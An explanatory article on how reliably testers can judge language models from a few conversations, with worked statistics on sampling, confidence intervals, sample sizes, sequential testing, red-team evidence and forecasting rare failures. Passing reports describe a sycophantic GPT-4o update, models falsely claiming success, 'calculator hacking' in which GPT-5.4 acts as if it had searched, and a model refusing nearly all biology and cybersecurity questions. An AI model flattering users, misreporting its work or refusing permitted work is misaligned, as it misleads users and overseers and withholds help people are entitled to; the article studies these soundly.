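# How reliable are expert impressions of language models?

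## What does a tester learn from talking to a language model?

A language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting which word comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, and their developers release new versions every few months. Around each release, people with long experience of earlier models talk to the new one and judge, for example, that it flatters less than the last version or finds bugs that the last one missed. These people are testers, whether they work for a company or write a blog. Their judgment is called a vibe check, an informal assessment made by using the model without a fixed test set or a scoring rule.

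Companies consult testers before they ship a model, and reviewers publish first impressions within hours of a launch. Both groups judge the model from a few dozen replies, though it could have given different ones.

### How a reply comes about

Jurafsky and Martin's textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (2026) gives an example in which a model continues the phrase "So long and thanks for". The model assigns a probability of 0.44 to "all" as the next word, 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that". The software then picks a word at random in proportion to these probabilities, which is called sampling. It adds the chosen word to the text, and the model computes new probabilities for the next word (after "all", "the" gets 0.77), and so on until the reply ends. The units are actually tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

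The probability of a whole reply is the product of these steps:

$$P(w_1, \dots, w_n \mid c) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(w_i \mid c, w_1, \dots, w_{i-1})$$

Here $c$ is the context, all the text the model is given before its reply begins. "All the" has probability 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. Over several hundred words the product becomes tiny, so the same prompt will rarely produce the same long reply twice. Early draws matter most, because every later word depends on them. For example, a reply that opens with "Congratulations" will probably not advise against the plan.

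A setting called temperature controls how much randomness enters. The University of Washington's *Large Language Models*, a set of lecture slides, contains the formula:

$$P_T(w) = \frac{e^{s(w)/T}}{\sum_{w'} e^{s(w')/T}}$$

Here $s(w)$ is the raw score the model gives word $w$, and $T$ is the temperature. At $T = 1$ the formula returns the model's own probabilities. If the four words above were the only candidates, a temperature of 0.5 would raise "all" from 0.44 to 0.58 and cut "that" from 0.08 to 0.02. A temperature of 2 would bring them closer together, at 0.35 and 0.15. At temperatures near zero, the model almost always picks the word with the highest score.

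Testers cannot always change the temperature. Anthropic's *Claude Platform* documentation lists an error for any non-default temperature on Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, and according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), the same request can fail on Claude Haiku 5.5, an October 2026 model. Haiku 5.5 may also generate reasoning before it replies, and the interface omits that text by default, so the tester reads only the last part of the generated text.

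The typed message is also only part of the context. It usually comes after a system prompt, a text in which the company or app maker sets the model's role and manner, and which the user normally never sees. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, made it sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on a Sunday night, and by its own account this quickly removed much of the harm. It began restoring the older model only on Monday, which took about a day. For some hours, then, users were talking to the same faulty model with different instructions, and it behaved better.

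Earlier messages in the conversation, including the model's replies, are also part of the context, so a flattering answer at the start becomes part of the text that the next answer continues. Some products add the user's saved instructions, or a memory, which is a set of notes the software keeps from past conversations. OpenAI found that user memory made the sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. Two testers who type the same sentence may therefore be giving the model quite different inputs, and someone with two years of stored chats about language models is an unusual user in this respect.

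A tester sometimes cannot be sure which model replied. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, automatic filters sent risky-looking prompts to the older Claude Opus 4.8 instead. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems* (2026), an article in the newsletter The Batch, the coding tool Claude Code recorded the switch in a separate log but did not mark it in the answer text.

### One prompt and four replies

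Suppose a tester wants to know whether a model flatters, and writes, "I'm quitting my job next month to open a bakery. I've never baked professionally. Good plan?" The replies and figures below are invented, but anyone can see a similar spread by sending the same prompt repeatedly.

| Possible reply | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| "What a wonderful leap! Your passion will carry you, and customers will taste it." | 15% |
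| "It could work, but many new food businesses lose money at first. How long would your savings last?" | 45% |
| "I'd hold off on resigning. Work weekends in a bakery first and see if you can stand the hours." | 30% |
| "Here is a ten-point checklist for opening a bakery, starting with the business licence." | 10% |

One conversation is one draw from this distribution. A tester who gets the top reply will report that the model flatters, and a colleague who gets the third will report that it is unusually candid. If two testers each try the prompt once, there is roughly a one-in-four chance (2 × 0.15 × 0.85) that they will disagree about whether the model gushes, even though both accurately describe what they saw.

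What they would both like to know is the behaviour rate: the share of conversations of a stated kind in which the model shows a given behaviour. For gushing, with this exact prompt in an empty chat, the rate is 15%. The "stated kind" can be as narrow as that or as wide as "people asking for advice on a career change", in which case the rate is an average over many contexts:

$$r = \sum_{c} K(c)\, P(\text{behaviour} \mid c)$$

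$K(c)$ is the share of conversations of that kind that have context $c$. If half of all would-be bakers use the wording above and the other half write an excited message that gets a gushing reply 40% of the time, the rate for the group is 27.5%, which is not the rate for either wording.

The rate at which a model does something means very little unless we know what kind of conversation the rate comes from. Evaluators of Claude Fable 5 counted how often the model refused a task or the software passed the task to Opus 4.8. The testing firm Artificial Analysis found that this happened on roughly 8% of the tasks in its broad index of economically useful work. The figure was about 35% on Agents' Last Exam, a set of long tasks. Another firm, Vals AI, found that the model refused nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. That week, a novelist could have honestly reported that Fable 5 rarely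 refuses, while a biologist could have honestly reported that it refuses everything.

### Existence, rate and change

Testers' statements about a model come in three sorts, and they need very different amounts of evidence.

An existence claim is a claim that the model can do a task at all, meaning that $r$ is above zero. One conversation can settle it, provided that the tester can check the result and knows which model produced it. In *Initial impressions of Claude Fable 5* (Willison, 2026), Simon Willison, a software developer who co-created the web framework Django, describes asking the model to get the full Python programming language running inside a protective sandbox. After a few exchanges he had a working package, which he put online for others to run. That one success is enough to show that Fable 5 could do this. A failure is much weaker evidence that a model can't do a task, since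 a model that succeeds one time in ten will usually fail on a single attempt.

A rate claim is a claim that a model does something often or rarely. One example comes from the system card (the safety and capability report that accompanies a model) for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic published in April 2026. Anthropic gave several models its "constitution", a document on how it wants them to behave, and asked each model 25 times whether it endorsed the text. Mythos Preview opened with "yes" in all 25 replies. Claude Sonnet 4.6 explicitly endorsed the document in 48% of replies and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 16%. A tester who asked each model once would have seen Mythos Preview's typical answer. The same tester would have had about an even chance of getting an explicit endorsement from Sonnet, and about a one in six chance of getting an unrepresentative one from Haiku.

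The hardest claim to support is a change claim, that a model does something more or less often than its predecessor did. It concerns the difference between two rates, $r_{\text{new}} - r_{\text{old}}$, so it carries the uncertainty of both, and both rates must refer to the same kind of conversation. The system card has a sound example. Outside evaluators ran Mythos Preview and the older Claude Opus 4.6 on the same tasks and found that false claims of success, among other lapses of rigour and honesty, were significantly less common with the newer model. Most change claims lack this kind of evidence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, quotes Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code at Anthropic, calling Fable 5 "the biggest step up I've felt in our models since Opus 4.5". Cherny works for the company that makes the models, but he also uses them all day and may well be right.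 Still, he was describing a feeling about the difference, and neither model was measured.

In conversation, people move from one kind of claim to another without noticing. "It flattered me" describes one reply, "it flatters people" is a claim about how often the model flatters, and "they've made it flatter people" is a claim that its developers changed its behavior.

### Vibe checks in practice

Before launching a model, OpenAI regularly runs vibe checks as well as automated tests, safety evaluations and trials with a small group of users. In a vibe check, experienced model designers spend a good deal of time with each candidate and ask whether it responds as the company's published guidelines intend. The company wants them to catch problems that don't show up in the numbers, and it acknowledges that this involves some "judgment and taste". It does not always act on their impressions. In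 April 2025 it released a sycophantic update although some testers had felt that something was slightly off.

Anthropic included a chapter of staff impressions in the Mythos Preview system card, explaining that the public would have no chance to form its own. Part of the chapter is the model's description of its own habits, produced after it read staff discussions about its behaviour. Anthropic tells readers to treat the chapter as illustrative, and warns that even the chapter's confident statements reflect "a particular context and interlocutor" and might not hold elsewhere. Unstructured impressions can't support much more than illustration.

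Smaller teams that build products on these models also work this way. For *Results-Actionability Gap*, van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 practitioners between February and May 2025, and 12 of them described starting with vibe checks. One called the checks "irreplaceable". Only three could explain clearly what they did. The most methodical, who was building a creative writing assistant, ran the same kind of prompt for a series of fictional characters, asked whether each line would sound right aloud, and recorded marks out of ten in a large spreadsheet, but still described the result as "based on vibes". Another used the vibe check only to decide what to look for, then generated many more replies under varied settings and had users rate them. This second use depends least on the impression being right, because a wrong hunch only leads to some extra samples.

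Public reviewers have less time. Willison wrote his first verdict on Fable 5 after about five and a half hours, most of which he spent on real work on his own software. He also ran his usual test, asking for a drawing of a pelican riding a bicycle, once at each of the model's five effort levels. The "high" setting used fewer tokens than "medium" (2,057 against 2,290), but Willison limited this result to "this particular run". A repeat might well have reversed the order.

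The best figures on ordinary users come from *From Feelings to Metrics* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 51 volunteers and found that 82% had vibe-tested a model. This is weak evidence about the general public, because the researchers recruited on sites such as X and Reddit, 94% of respondents were AI experts or had another technical background, and 92% used AI tools every day. The survey also defined vibe-testing broadly, counting people who notice a model's qualities without setting out to test anything.

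The answers about method are more useful. Nearly three quarters of respondents try tasks from their own work, and 65% compare the outputs of different models. About half make up new prompts each time, and only 10% keep a consistent set. Only 39% typically send the same prompt more than once, the one habit on the list that would show a tester the spread of replies in the bakery table.

Asked what benchmarks (standard test sets with fixed scoring) fail to measure well, 61% of respondents chose fit with their own workflow, 41% style, tone or personality, 34% the handling of vague requests and 32% stability. 86% had met a model that felt significantly better or worse than its scores suggested. Itzhak and colleagues read this as a gap between benchmarks and experience. For workflow and tone that is surely part of the explanation, because few benchmarks try to score them. But an impression from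 a few improvised prompts would often differ from the benchmark score even if the score were perfect, and the survey cannot separate the two explanations.

### Four sources of error

The bakery tester can be misled by chance if they try once and happen to get the gushing reply. More conversations reduce this error, but they don't correct for an unrepresentative choice of prompts. A tester who always writes the excited version will get an increasingly precise estimate that 40% of replies gush, while the typical user may see a rate closer to 15%. The same problem affects testers who ask only about subjects they know.

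Testers differ when they have to decide what counts as flattery. The fourth reply in the table, the checklist, contains no praise, but it helps with a risky plan without mentioning the risk. One tester will count it as flattery and another will not, so they will report rates of 25% and 15% from identical replies.

Memory and expectation also bias testers' impressions. A gushing reply is funny, so testers remember it better than forty sensible ones. A tester who has read that the new version flatters users will be watching for flattery. Claims that a model has changed are the most vulnerable to these biases, because testers often have only their memory of the old version to compare against. When Cherny compared Fable 5 with the arrival of Opus 4.5, for example, he was recalling something from seven months earlier.

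## How many conversations does it take to notice a behaviour, or a change in it?

The number depends on what the tester wants to claim. Five conversations will usually reveal something a model does half the time, but 2,000 with each of two versions may not be enough to show that a behaviour has gone from one conversation in a hundred to two. These figures assume that every conversation is an independent draw, meaning a fresh chat of the stated kind that shares nothing with the others. A tester's conversations usually resemble one another, so real testers need more.

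### Seeing a behaviour once

Suppose a model shows a behaviour in a share $p$ of conversations. One conversation misses it with probability $1-p$, and $n$ conversations in a row all miss it with probability $(1-p)^n$. The chance of seeing it at least once is therefore

$$P(\text{at least one}) = 1 - (1-p)^n$$

If a behaviour appears in a proportion $p$ of replies, a tester needs $n = \ln 0.05 / \ln(1-p)$ conversations, rounded up, for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. For the bakery prompt, where 15% of replies gush, a tester has a 56% chance of seeing gushing in five conversations and needs 19 for a 95% chance.

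| Behaviour rate | Chance of seeing it in 10 conversations | Chance in 50 | Conversations for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.9% | almost 100% | 5 |
| 10% | 65% | 99.5% | 29 |
| 5% | 40% | 92% | 59 |
| 1% | 10% | 39% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 2,995 |

For rare behaviours the last column is close to $3/p$, because $\ln 0.05$ is almost exactly −3 and $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$ when $p$ is small. A behaviour that occurs in one conversation in ten will almost certainly appear in a few dozen conversations, but one that occurs in one in a hundred probably won't.

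*Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) gives a rougher version of the same rule: with $n$ samples, any rate below $1/n$ will probably look like zero. This is slightly too pessimistic for rates just below $1/n$. The chance of seeing nothing is about 37% at a rate of $1/n$, and it exceeds one half only when the rate is below about $0.7/n$.

A single reply per request can miss behaviour that appears over many tries. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to five small open models that had been through safety training. They took one reply per request with the randomness switched off, then 10,000 replies per request at temperature 1. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6% of the requests on the single try, and with 74% of them at least once in 10,000 tries. For Olmo-3-7B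 the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%. Qwen2.5-7B tied with Llama-3.1-8B on the single try, but complied with only 63.9% of the requests at least once in 10,000.

Another model judged which replies were harmful, and its mistakes may have made the 74% too high. If it wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000, about 63% of requests would get at least one false hit in 10,000 replies. But a judge with the same error rate for every model could not have produced both 74% and 17.9%, so much of the difference between the models is probably real.

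### Estimating how often it happens

A tester who sees a behaviour in five conversations out of ten will naturally guess a rate of 50%. But a model with a true rate of 30% will show the behaviour in five or more of ten conversations about 15% of the time. A confidence interval shows how far off the guess could be by giving a range of true rates that fit the result. The method used to calculate a 95% interval produces ranges that contain the true rate about 95% of the time.

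One reliable version, the Wilson interval, keeps every candidate rate $r$ that satisfies

$$|\hat p - r| \le 1.96\sqrt{\frac{r(1-r)}{n}}$$

Here $\hat p$ is the observed share, and the square root is the standard error, the typical distance between an observed share and the true one. The 1.96 comes from the bell curve, which has 95% of its area within 1.96 standard errors of the centre. Seeing the behaviour in five of ten conversations is consistent with true rates from about 24% to 76%, so the tester cannot tell whether the model does this in a quarter of conversations or three quarters. Seeing it in 50 of 100 narrows the range to 40–60%, and in 500 of 1,000 to 47–53%. Halving the width of the range takes four times as many conversations.

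Anthropic's 25 repeats of its constitution question were enough for a coarse answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave 12 explicit endorsements, which is consistent with a true rate from 30% to 66%, and Claude Haiku 4.5 gave four, which is consistent with 6% to 35%. These ranges overlap slightly, but the difference is probably real, because a gap this wide would appear only about 3% of the time if both models had the same rate. Testers who compare two intervals by eye often overlook that the true rates could be equal only if both estimates were badly off, in opposite directions.

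When a tester sees no hits at all, a common shortcut breaks down. It puts the observed share into the standard error, so zero hits produce an interval from 0% to 0%, as though the tester were certain. *Safety evaluation and confidence intervals* (1997), an article on clinical studies, points out that the usual approximate methods do not apply in this case. The remedy is to look for the highest rate at which $n$ clean conversations would still happen 5% of the time. Solving $(1-p)^n = 0.05$ gives

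$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

This is the rule of three, which James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand set out in the medical journal JAMA in 1983, in an article called "If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?" Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, urged surgeons to remember the rule whenever they read of a complication rate of zero, and recommended it for more than 30 patients. At 30, the rule gives an upper limit of 10%, and the exact formula gives 9.5%. A tester who has held 30 conversations without a single flattering reply can therefore say only that the model flatters in fewer than about one conversation in ten.

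*Estimating risk when zero events have been observed* gives the example of a hospital that moves 100 low-risk heart patients to beds without monitors and sees no cardiac arrests. By the rule of three, the risk could still be as high as 3%. Similarly, Claude Mythos Preview answered "yes" 25 times out of 25, but it could still open up to 11% of its replies differently.

The rule ignores everything the tester knew beforehand. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues for using that knowledge, which in a Bayesian analysis takes the form of a prior, a starting distribution of beliefs about the rate. Priors meant to express ignorance produce different estimates when the behaviour never appears. After 30 clean conversations, one standard choice puts the average estimate at 3.1% and another at 1.6%. Using the upper limit to be cautious can also distort later calculations.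 For example, a company that planned for a 10% flattery rate because 30 conversations had shown none might spend a great deal on a very rare problem. An experienced tester has real information to put into a prior. If sister models flattered in three conversations out of 200, it is reasonable to expect a similar rate here. But this assumes the new model resembles the old ones, which is often what the tester wants to find out.

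### Telling two models apart

Two numbers describe a test of a change claim. The significance level is the chance of a false alarm when the rates are equal, conventionally 5%. Statistical power is the chance of detecting a difference of a stated size when it exists, and 80% is the usual target. The number of conversations per model is then approximately

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\bigl[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\bigr]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

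The 1.96 limits false alarms and the 0.84 gives 80% power. Together they contribute a factor of 7.85. The square bracket measures the random noise in the two rates, and it is divided by the square of the gap between them. For a rise from 10% to 30%, the bracket is 0.09 + 0.21 = 0.30 and the squared gap is 0.04, so $n$ = 7.85 × 0.30 / 0.04, or about 59.

| Old rate | New rate | Conversations with each model |
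|---|---|---|
| 15% | 60% | 15 |
| 10% | 30% | 59 |
| 15% | 25% | 248 |
| 5% | 10% | 432 |
| 50% | 55% | 1,562 |
| 1% | 2% | 2,316 |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | about 23,500 |

The squared gap in the denominator explains most of this table. When the gap shrinks to a tenth of its size, the denominator shrinks to a hundredth, and the noise does not fall nearly as fast. For a rare behaviour whose rate doubles from $p$ to $2p$, the formula simplifies to about $23.5/p$ conversations per model. Seeing the behaviour once takes about $3/p$, so detecting the doubling takes roughly eight times as many conversations with each version.

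Large shifts take fewer conversations to detect. If a behaviour goes from 10% of replies to 90%, five conversations with each model will produce a statistically significant difference about 74% of the time, by an exact calculation (the formula is unreliable for such small numbers). An impression of a shift that large can be trustworthy after a handful of chats. If the behaviour starts at the bakery prompt's 15%, a tester who has ten conversations with each model has an 80% chance of detecting a change only if the new rate is at least about two thirds. With 30 conversations each, the new rate must be at least about 46%. When the change is smaller, the tester will often miss it or notice something that isn't there.

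Small tests also exaggerate the changes they detect. With ten conversations per model, the smallest difference that reaches the 5% level in an exact test is the behaviour appearing in five conversations with one model and none with the other. If the true rate rises from 10% to 30%, any significant result will therefore show a change of at least 50 points, when the real change is 20.

Researchers who plan such comparisons get similar figures. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026), which compares models' behaviour in the chat window and through the programming interface, calculates that telling 57% from 50% takes 796 replies per condition. For AI agents tested on whole sets of tasks, *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) reports that detecting a two-point improvement in the share of tasks solved at the first attempt takes nine complete runs per agent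 for 80% power, and 15 for 95%. The paper describes the growth in runs for smaller effects as exponential, but in the standard formula it is quadratic, so detecting an effect half as large takes about four times as many runs.

A model can also change a lot through steps that are each too small to notice. Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn to Reject Their Own Bad Reasoning Steps?*, estimated how likely a model was to reach the right answer from successive points in its own reasoning. In one example that probability fell from 0.891 to 0.188, but no single step showed a statistically detectable drop. The average step lowered the probability by about five points, and detecting a drop that small would have taken some 1,600 attempts from the point before the step and as many from the point after it. The same could happen across a series of model releases. A tester who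 compares each version only with the previous one may find nothing every time, while a comparison with the version from two years ago would reveal the change after a few dozen conversations.

### Ratings in place of counts

A yes-or-no count throws information away. A reply that just misses the tester's idea of flattery counts the same as a blunt one. If the tester rates each reply on a scale instead, the number needed per model is

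$$n = \frac{2 \times 7.85\,\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the ratings, or how much they typically vary from reply to reply, and $\Delta$ is the difference between the two averages.

Suppose a tester rates the flattery in each reply from 0 to 10, and the average rises from 4 for the old model to 5 for the new one, with a standard deviation of 2 for both. The tester needs 63 replies from each model to detect the change. If the ratings follow a bell curve and the tester records only whether each reply scores above 4, the rate rises from 50% to 69%, and the tester needs 100 replies from each. If the tester records only the most embarrassing replies, which make up 5% of the old model's output and 12.6% of the new one's, the number rises to 214. Ratings have the largest advantage over yes/no records when the replies of interest are the extreme end of a general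 shift.

Average scores can also make a change harder to detect. If the typical reply stays the same but the share of outbursts rises from 1% to 2%, the average barely moves. With a standard deviation of 1 and outbursts that score four points higher, the averages differ by 0.04. By the formula, detecting that difference takes almost 10,000 replies per model, while detecting the change by counting outbursts takes 2,316.

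Very small samples can easily miss large effects with graded measurements too. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026) describes a protocol for auditing which brands a model recommends when asked the same question repeatedly, and its main measurement is a count of brands. With five repeats, the number used in several published audits, the power to detect even a large effect in a single comparison was 15% to 23%. With ten repeats it was 43% to 63%, and it first reached 80% at 15 to 25 repeats.

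### Stopping when a difference appears

All these figures assume that the tester chooses the number of conversations in advance. In a vibe check, the tester instead talks to both models until something strikes them, and then writes it up.

If two versions of a model are identical and both gush at the bakery prompt 15% of the time, there is a 25.5% chance that one will gush and the other won't when a tester sends the prompt to each. A tester who repeats the comparison until this happens has a 95% chance of finding such a difference within ten pairs of replies. Half of these testers will report that the new version flatters more, and half that it flatters less.

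Repeating a significance test as results come in raises the risk of a false alarm. Someone who tests at the 5% level after each of five equal batches, and stops at the first positive result, has a 14% chance of finding a difference between identical models. With ten batches the chance is 19%, and a tester who never stops is certain to find one eventually. Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing*, call this "peeking" and correct for it with Pocock's rule, a method from clinical trials. The rule applies the same stricter threshold at every look, about 1.6% for five looks, to keep the total risk of a false alarm at 5%. This makes the test somewhat less likely to detect a real difference, but a test that can stop early often finishes much sooner. Arviv and colleagues applied the approach to stored results for 206 models that handle images and text, and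 found that they could skip 80% of the evaluation if they accepted a margin of 2.5 points either way on each model's score.

Pocock's rule requires the evaluator to fix the number of looks in advance. A confidence sequence lets them stop whenever they like, because it gives an interval after each result and the chance that any of these intervals excludes the true value is at most 5%. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) combines such sequences with a method for choosing which questions to ask next. In the simulations for *Rank Confidence Sequences* (2026), only the ordinary fixed-sample rankings became unreliable under continuous monitoring.

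None of these methods makes it easy to separate similar models, and successive versions from one developer are often similar. The sequential method in *Rank Confidence Sequences* needed 6.2% of the full evaluation to identify the top three of 395 models on MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of knowledge, but 31% when the comparison included only the twenty highest-scoring models. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of ways to shorten benchmarks, warns that separating close models may require almost the whole test.

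Testers also watch for many things at once. Someone who compares two identical models on twenty unrelated traits, testing each at the 5% level, has a 64% chance of finding at least one spurious difference. The easiest protection is to treat an apparent difference as a hunch and check it on a fixed number of new conversations.

### Clean records and single failures

Safety testers often red-team a single model, meaning they attack it to find its faults, and see it misbehave only once or not at all. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, worked out how much evidence such results provide.

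Kaur calculated the chance that each of eight public test suites would detect an improvement if a model did something harmful in 1% of tests and its successor did so in 0.5%. The chance ranged from 14.9% for XSTest, which has 250 prompts, to 59.3% for the 2,100-question Chinese subset of SafetyBench. For AdvBench, one of the most widely cited suites, with 520 prompts, it was 22.6%. An 80% chance would require about 4,670 prompts per model, or 3,679 if the tester looks only for an improvement. For a more common harm, with a rate of 8%, half of the suites had enough prompts. Kaur assumed the harm rates and compared the suites only by size, although XSTest actually measures excessive refusals and SafetyBench consists of multiple-choice questions.

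A clean record on one model can still be informative when the same test is too small for a comparison. Kaur measured this with a likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable an observation is if one hypothesis is true than if another is. The riskier hypothesis is a harm rate of $p$, and the safer one is half of that. After $n$ independent prompts without a failure, the ratio of the riskier to the safer is

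$$\Lambda_0 = \left(\frac{1-p}{1-p/2}\right)^n$$

and after exactly one failure in $n$ prompts it is $\Lambda_1 = 2\left(\frac{1-p}{1-p/2}\right)^{n-1}$. The 2 appears because the riskier model is twice as likely to fail on any given prompt. Converted from Kaur's figures into odds, the results for a suite of 520 prompts are as follows.

| Riskier rate against safer rate | No failures in 520 | Exactly one failure in 520 |
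|---|---|---|
| 1% against 0.5% | 13.7 to 1 for the safer | 6.8 to 1 for the safer |
| 0.5% against 0.25% | 3.7 to 1 for the safer | 1.8 to 1 for the safer |
| 0.1% against 0.05% | 1.3 to 1 for the safer | 1.5 to 1 for the riskier |
| 0.01% against 0.005% | 1.03 to 1 for the safer | 1.9 to 1 for the riskier |

In the top two rows, a single failure is evidence that the model is the safer one. A model that fails 1% of the time would average about five failures in 520 prompts, so one is surprisingly few. In the bottom row, seeing no failures is almost no evidence either way, because both models would usually pass.

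A clean record is stronger evidence than a failure when the riskier rate is above about $0.69/n$, and weaker when it is below. That threshold is 0.13% for 520 prompts and about 2.3% for a tester with 30 conversations. If a model flatters in either 10% or 5% of conversations, exactly one flattering reply in 30 conversations favours the lower rate by about 2.4 to 1, though most people who had just been flattered would lean towards the higher one.

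How strong the evidence must be depends on how bad a mistake would be. In Kaur's example, a regulator thinks releasing an unsafe model is a hundred times worse than an unnecessary delay, and initially considers the model equally likely to be safe or unsafe. A clean record must then favour safety by 100 to 1 to justify release. That takes 915 prompts if the harm rate in question is 1%, and 92,097 if it is 0.01%. The regulator needs far fewer prompts if safe and unsafe models respond to them very differently.

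One failure that the tester can reproduce is enough to show that a model is capable of a behaviour, and no clean record can provide evidence as strong on that question. Kaur calculates that if a procedure produces false positives with probability $\varepsilon$, a reproduced failure favours "capable" over "incapable" by $1/\varepsilon$ to 1, or 100 to 1 at a 1% false positive rate. A company deciding whether a safeguard is unbreakable needs only one such failure to conclude that it isn't.

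One failure does not prove that the failure is common, since one hit in ten conversations is consistent with any rate from about 2% to 40%. It also doesn't prove that the model is worse than its predecessor, unless the tester knows how the predecessor would have done on the same number of attempts. Kaur warns against comparing the $1/\varepsilon$ figure with the value of a clean record, which would make one failure look many times more informative than hundreds of passes. The $1/\varepsilon$ figure concerns whether the model can fail, while the value of a clean record concerns how often it does.

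### Behaviours too rare to see

Some failures matter even if they occur in one reply in a million, since popular models answer billions of requests. No tester can find these by chatting, and even a developer with access to real traffic struggles. Researchers at OpenAI took conversations that users had held with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*). They used these replies to predict the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, then compared the predictions with the rates after release. Across three releases, the predictions were generally within a factor of two to five of the actual rates.

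Williams and colleagues used simulated conversations to predict how often GPT-5.4 would misbehave. Their worst prediction was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had done a search. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real figure was 35.2. They traced most of the error to differences between the simulation and the live product, which a larger sample would not have removed. Even at the higher rate, a tester would need about 8,500 conversations for a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once. The team set its threshold for detecting a new misbehaviour at about 0.003%, or one in 33,000. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million.

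In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) present a way to forecast failures that have not yet happened. A single reply shows only whether the model misbehaved that time. Each query also has some probability of producing the behaviour, which they call its elicitation probability. A query that has never produced a bad reply may have an elicitation probability of one in a billion or one in a hundred, and this difference helps predict future failures.

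They measured this probability for each of up to 1,000 test queries, kept the ten highest, and converted each probability $p$ into a score, $\psi = -\log(-\log p)$. They then plotted the scores against the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high. Extreme value theory, the statistics of floods and other record events, explains why the points at the top of the range tend to fall on a straight line. Extending the line gives a forecast for the worst query in a much larger set.

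Suppose one query in 100 has an elicitation probability above $10^{-6}$ and one in 1,000 has a probability above $10^{-4}$. The exponent has shrunk from 6 to 4, and on a straight line every further factor of ten divides it by 1.5 again. The forecast for the worst query in 10,000 is then $10^{-2.67}$, or 0.2%, and for the worst in 100,000 it is $10^{-1.78}$, or 1.7%. Even if a developer's thousand test queries all looked harmless, a wider release would probably bring one that elicits the behaviour in about one try out of 60.

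Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude models, using queries that asked how to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. From 900 queries they forecast the highest elicitation probability among 90,000, and 86% of these forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. Over all the sizes they tried, some nearly three orders of magnitude apart, the share was 72%. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. They also found that many queries that each rarely succeed can add up to a serious risk. If 100,000 queries each succeed once in 50,000 tries, there is an 86% chance of at least one success.

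A factor of ten is a wide margin, and with ten data points the line is sensitive to which queries are in the test set. In most of the experiments the "behaviour" was one particular sentence or keyword, because its probability can be computed directly from the model's word probabilities. Outside testers rarely have access to those, so they have to estimate each elicitation probability by repeated sampling. Jones and colleagues did this with Claude 3.5 Haiku, drawing 100 to 500 replies to every query.

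Angell and colleagues later made the sampling cheaper. They altered a model's internal activity so that it misbehaved more often, collected its replies, and then weighted each reply by how much more or less probable it was under the original model:

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{P_{\text{original}}(x_i)}{P_{\text{altered}}(x_i)}\, h(x_i)$$

Here $h(x_i)$ is 1 if reply $x_i$ is harmful and 0 if not. This technique, importance sampling, matched the brute-force estimates with a tenth to a twentieth of the samples, and could measure a probability of about one in 10,000 with 500 replies. Estimates from 30% of a set of 7,725 queries accurately predicted the worst cases in the rest. The method needs the model's weights, so it suits developers and people who study open models. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) offers another estimator whose results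 could be used in the forecast of Jones and colleagues.

The method in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) needs only the model's replies. It starts with random prompts, keeps those with the worst results, generates variations on them, keeps the worst again, and multiplies the shares it kept. If it keeps a tenth each time, three rounds bring it to the worst thousandth of prompts. With as few as 200 evaluations, it estimated how often 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, produced extremely long output. But the prompts are constructed mathematically, not taken from users, and Eshra and colleagues say the probabilities do not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

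*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) reports the most direct test of the original forecast. The test used real user messages that a public dataset had marked as toxic, and measured how likely each was to make a model begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven open models tested. In one case, chosen because the error was large, the highest value among 2,050 other prompts was almost 100 times the forecast made from 250 test prompts.

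Schwarzer and Niekum identify two ways the forecast can be too low. The probabilities may rise faster than the straight line allows, or the larger set may contain a rare kind of prompt that the test set lacks. In the second case, the line describes only the ordinary prompts, however well it fits them. They fine-tuned the models so that their worst cases would follow the line, which reduced the squared error by factors of 14 to 60 in two artificial settings and by about three on the toxic messages. A tester who cannot retrain the model has to find the missing kind of prompt instead.

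## How far do findings from one tester's own prompts carry?

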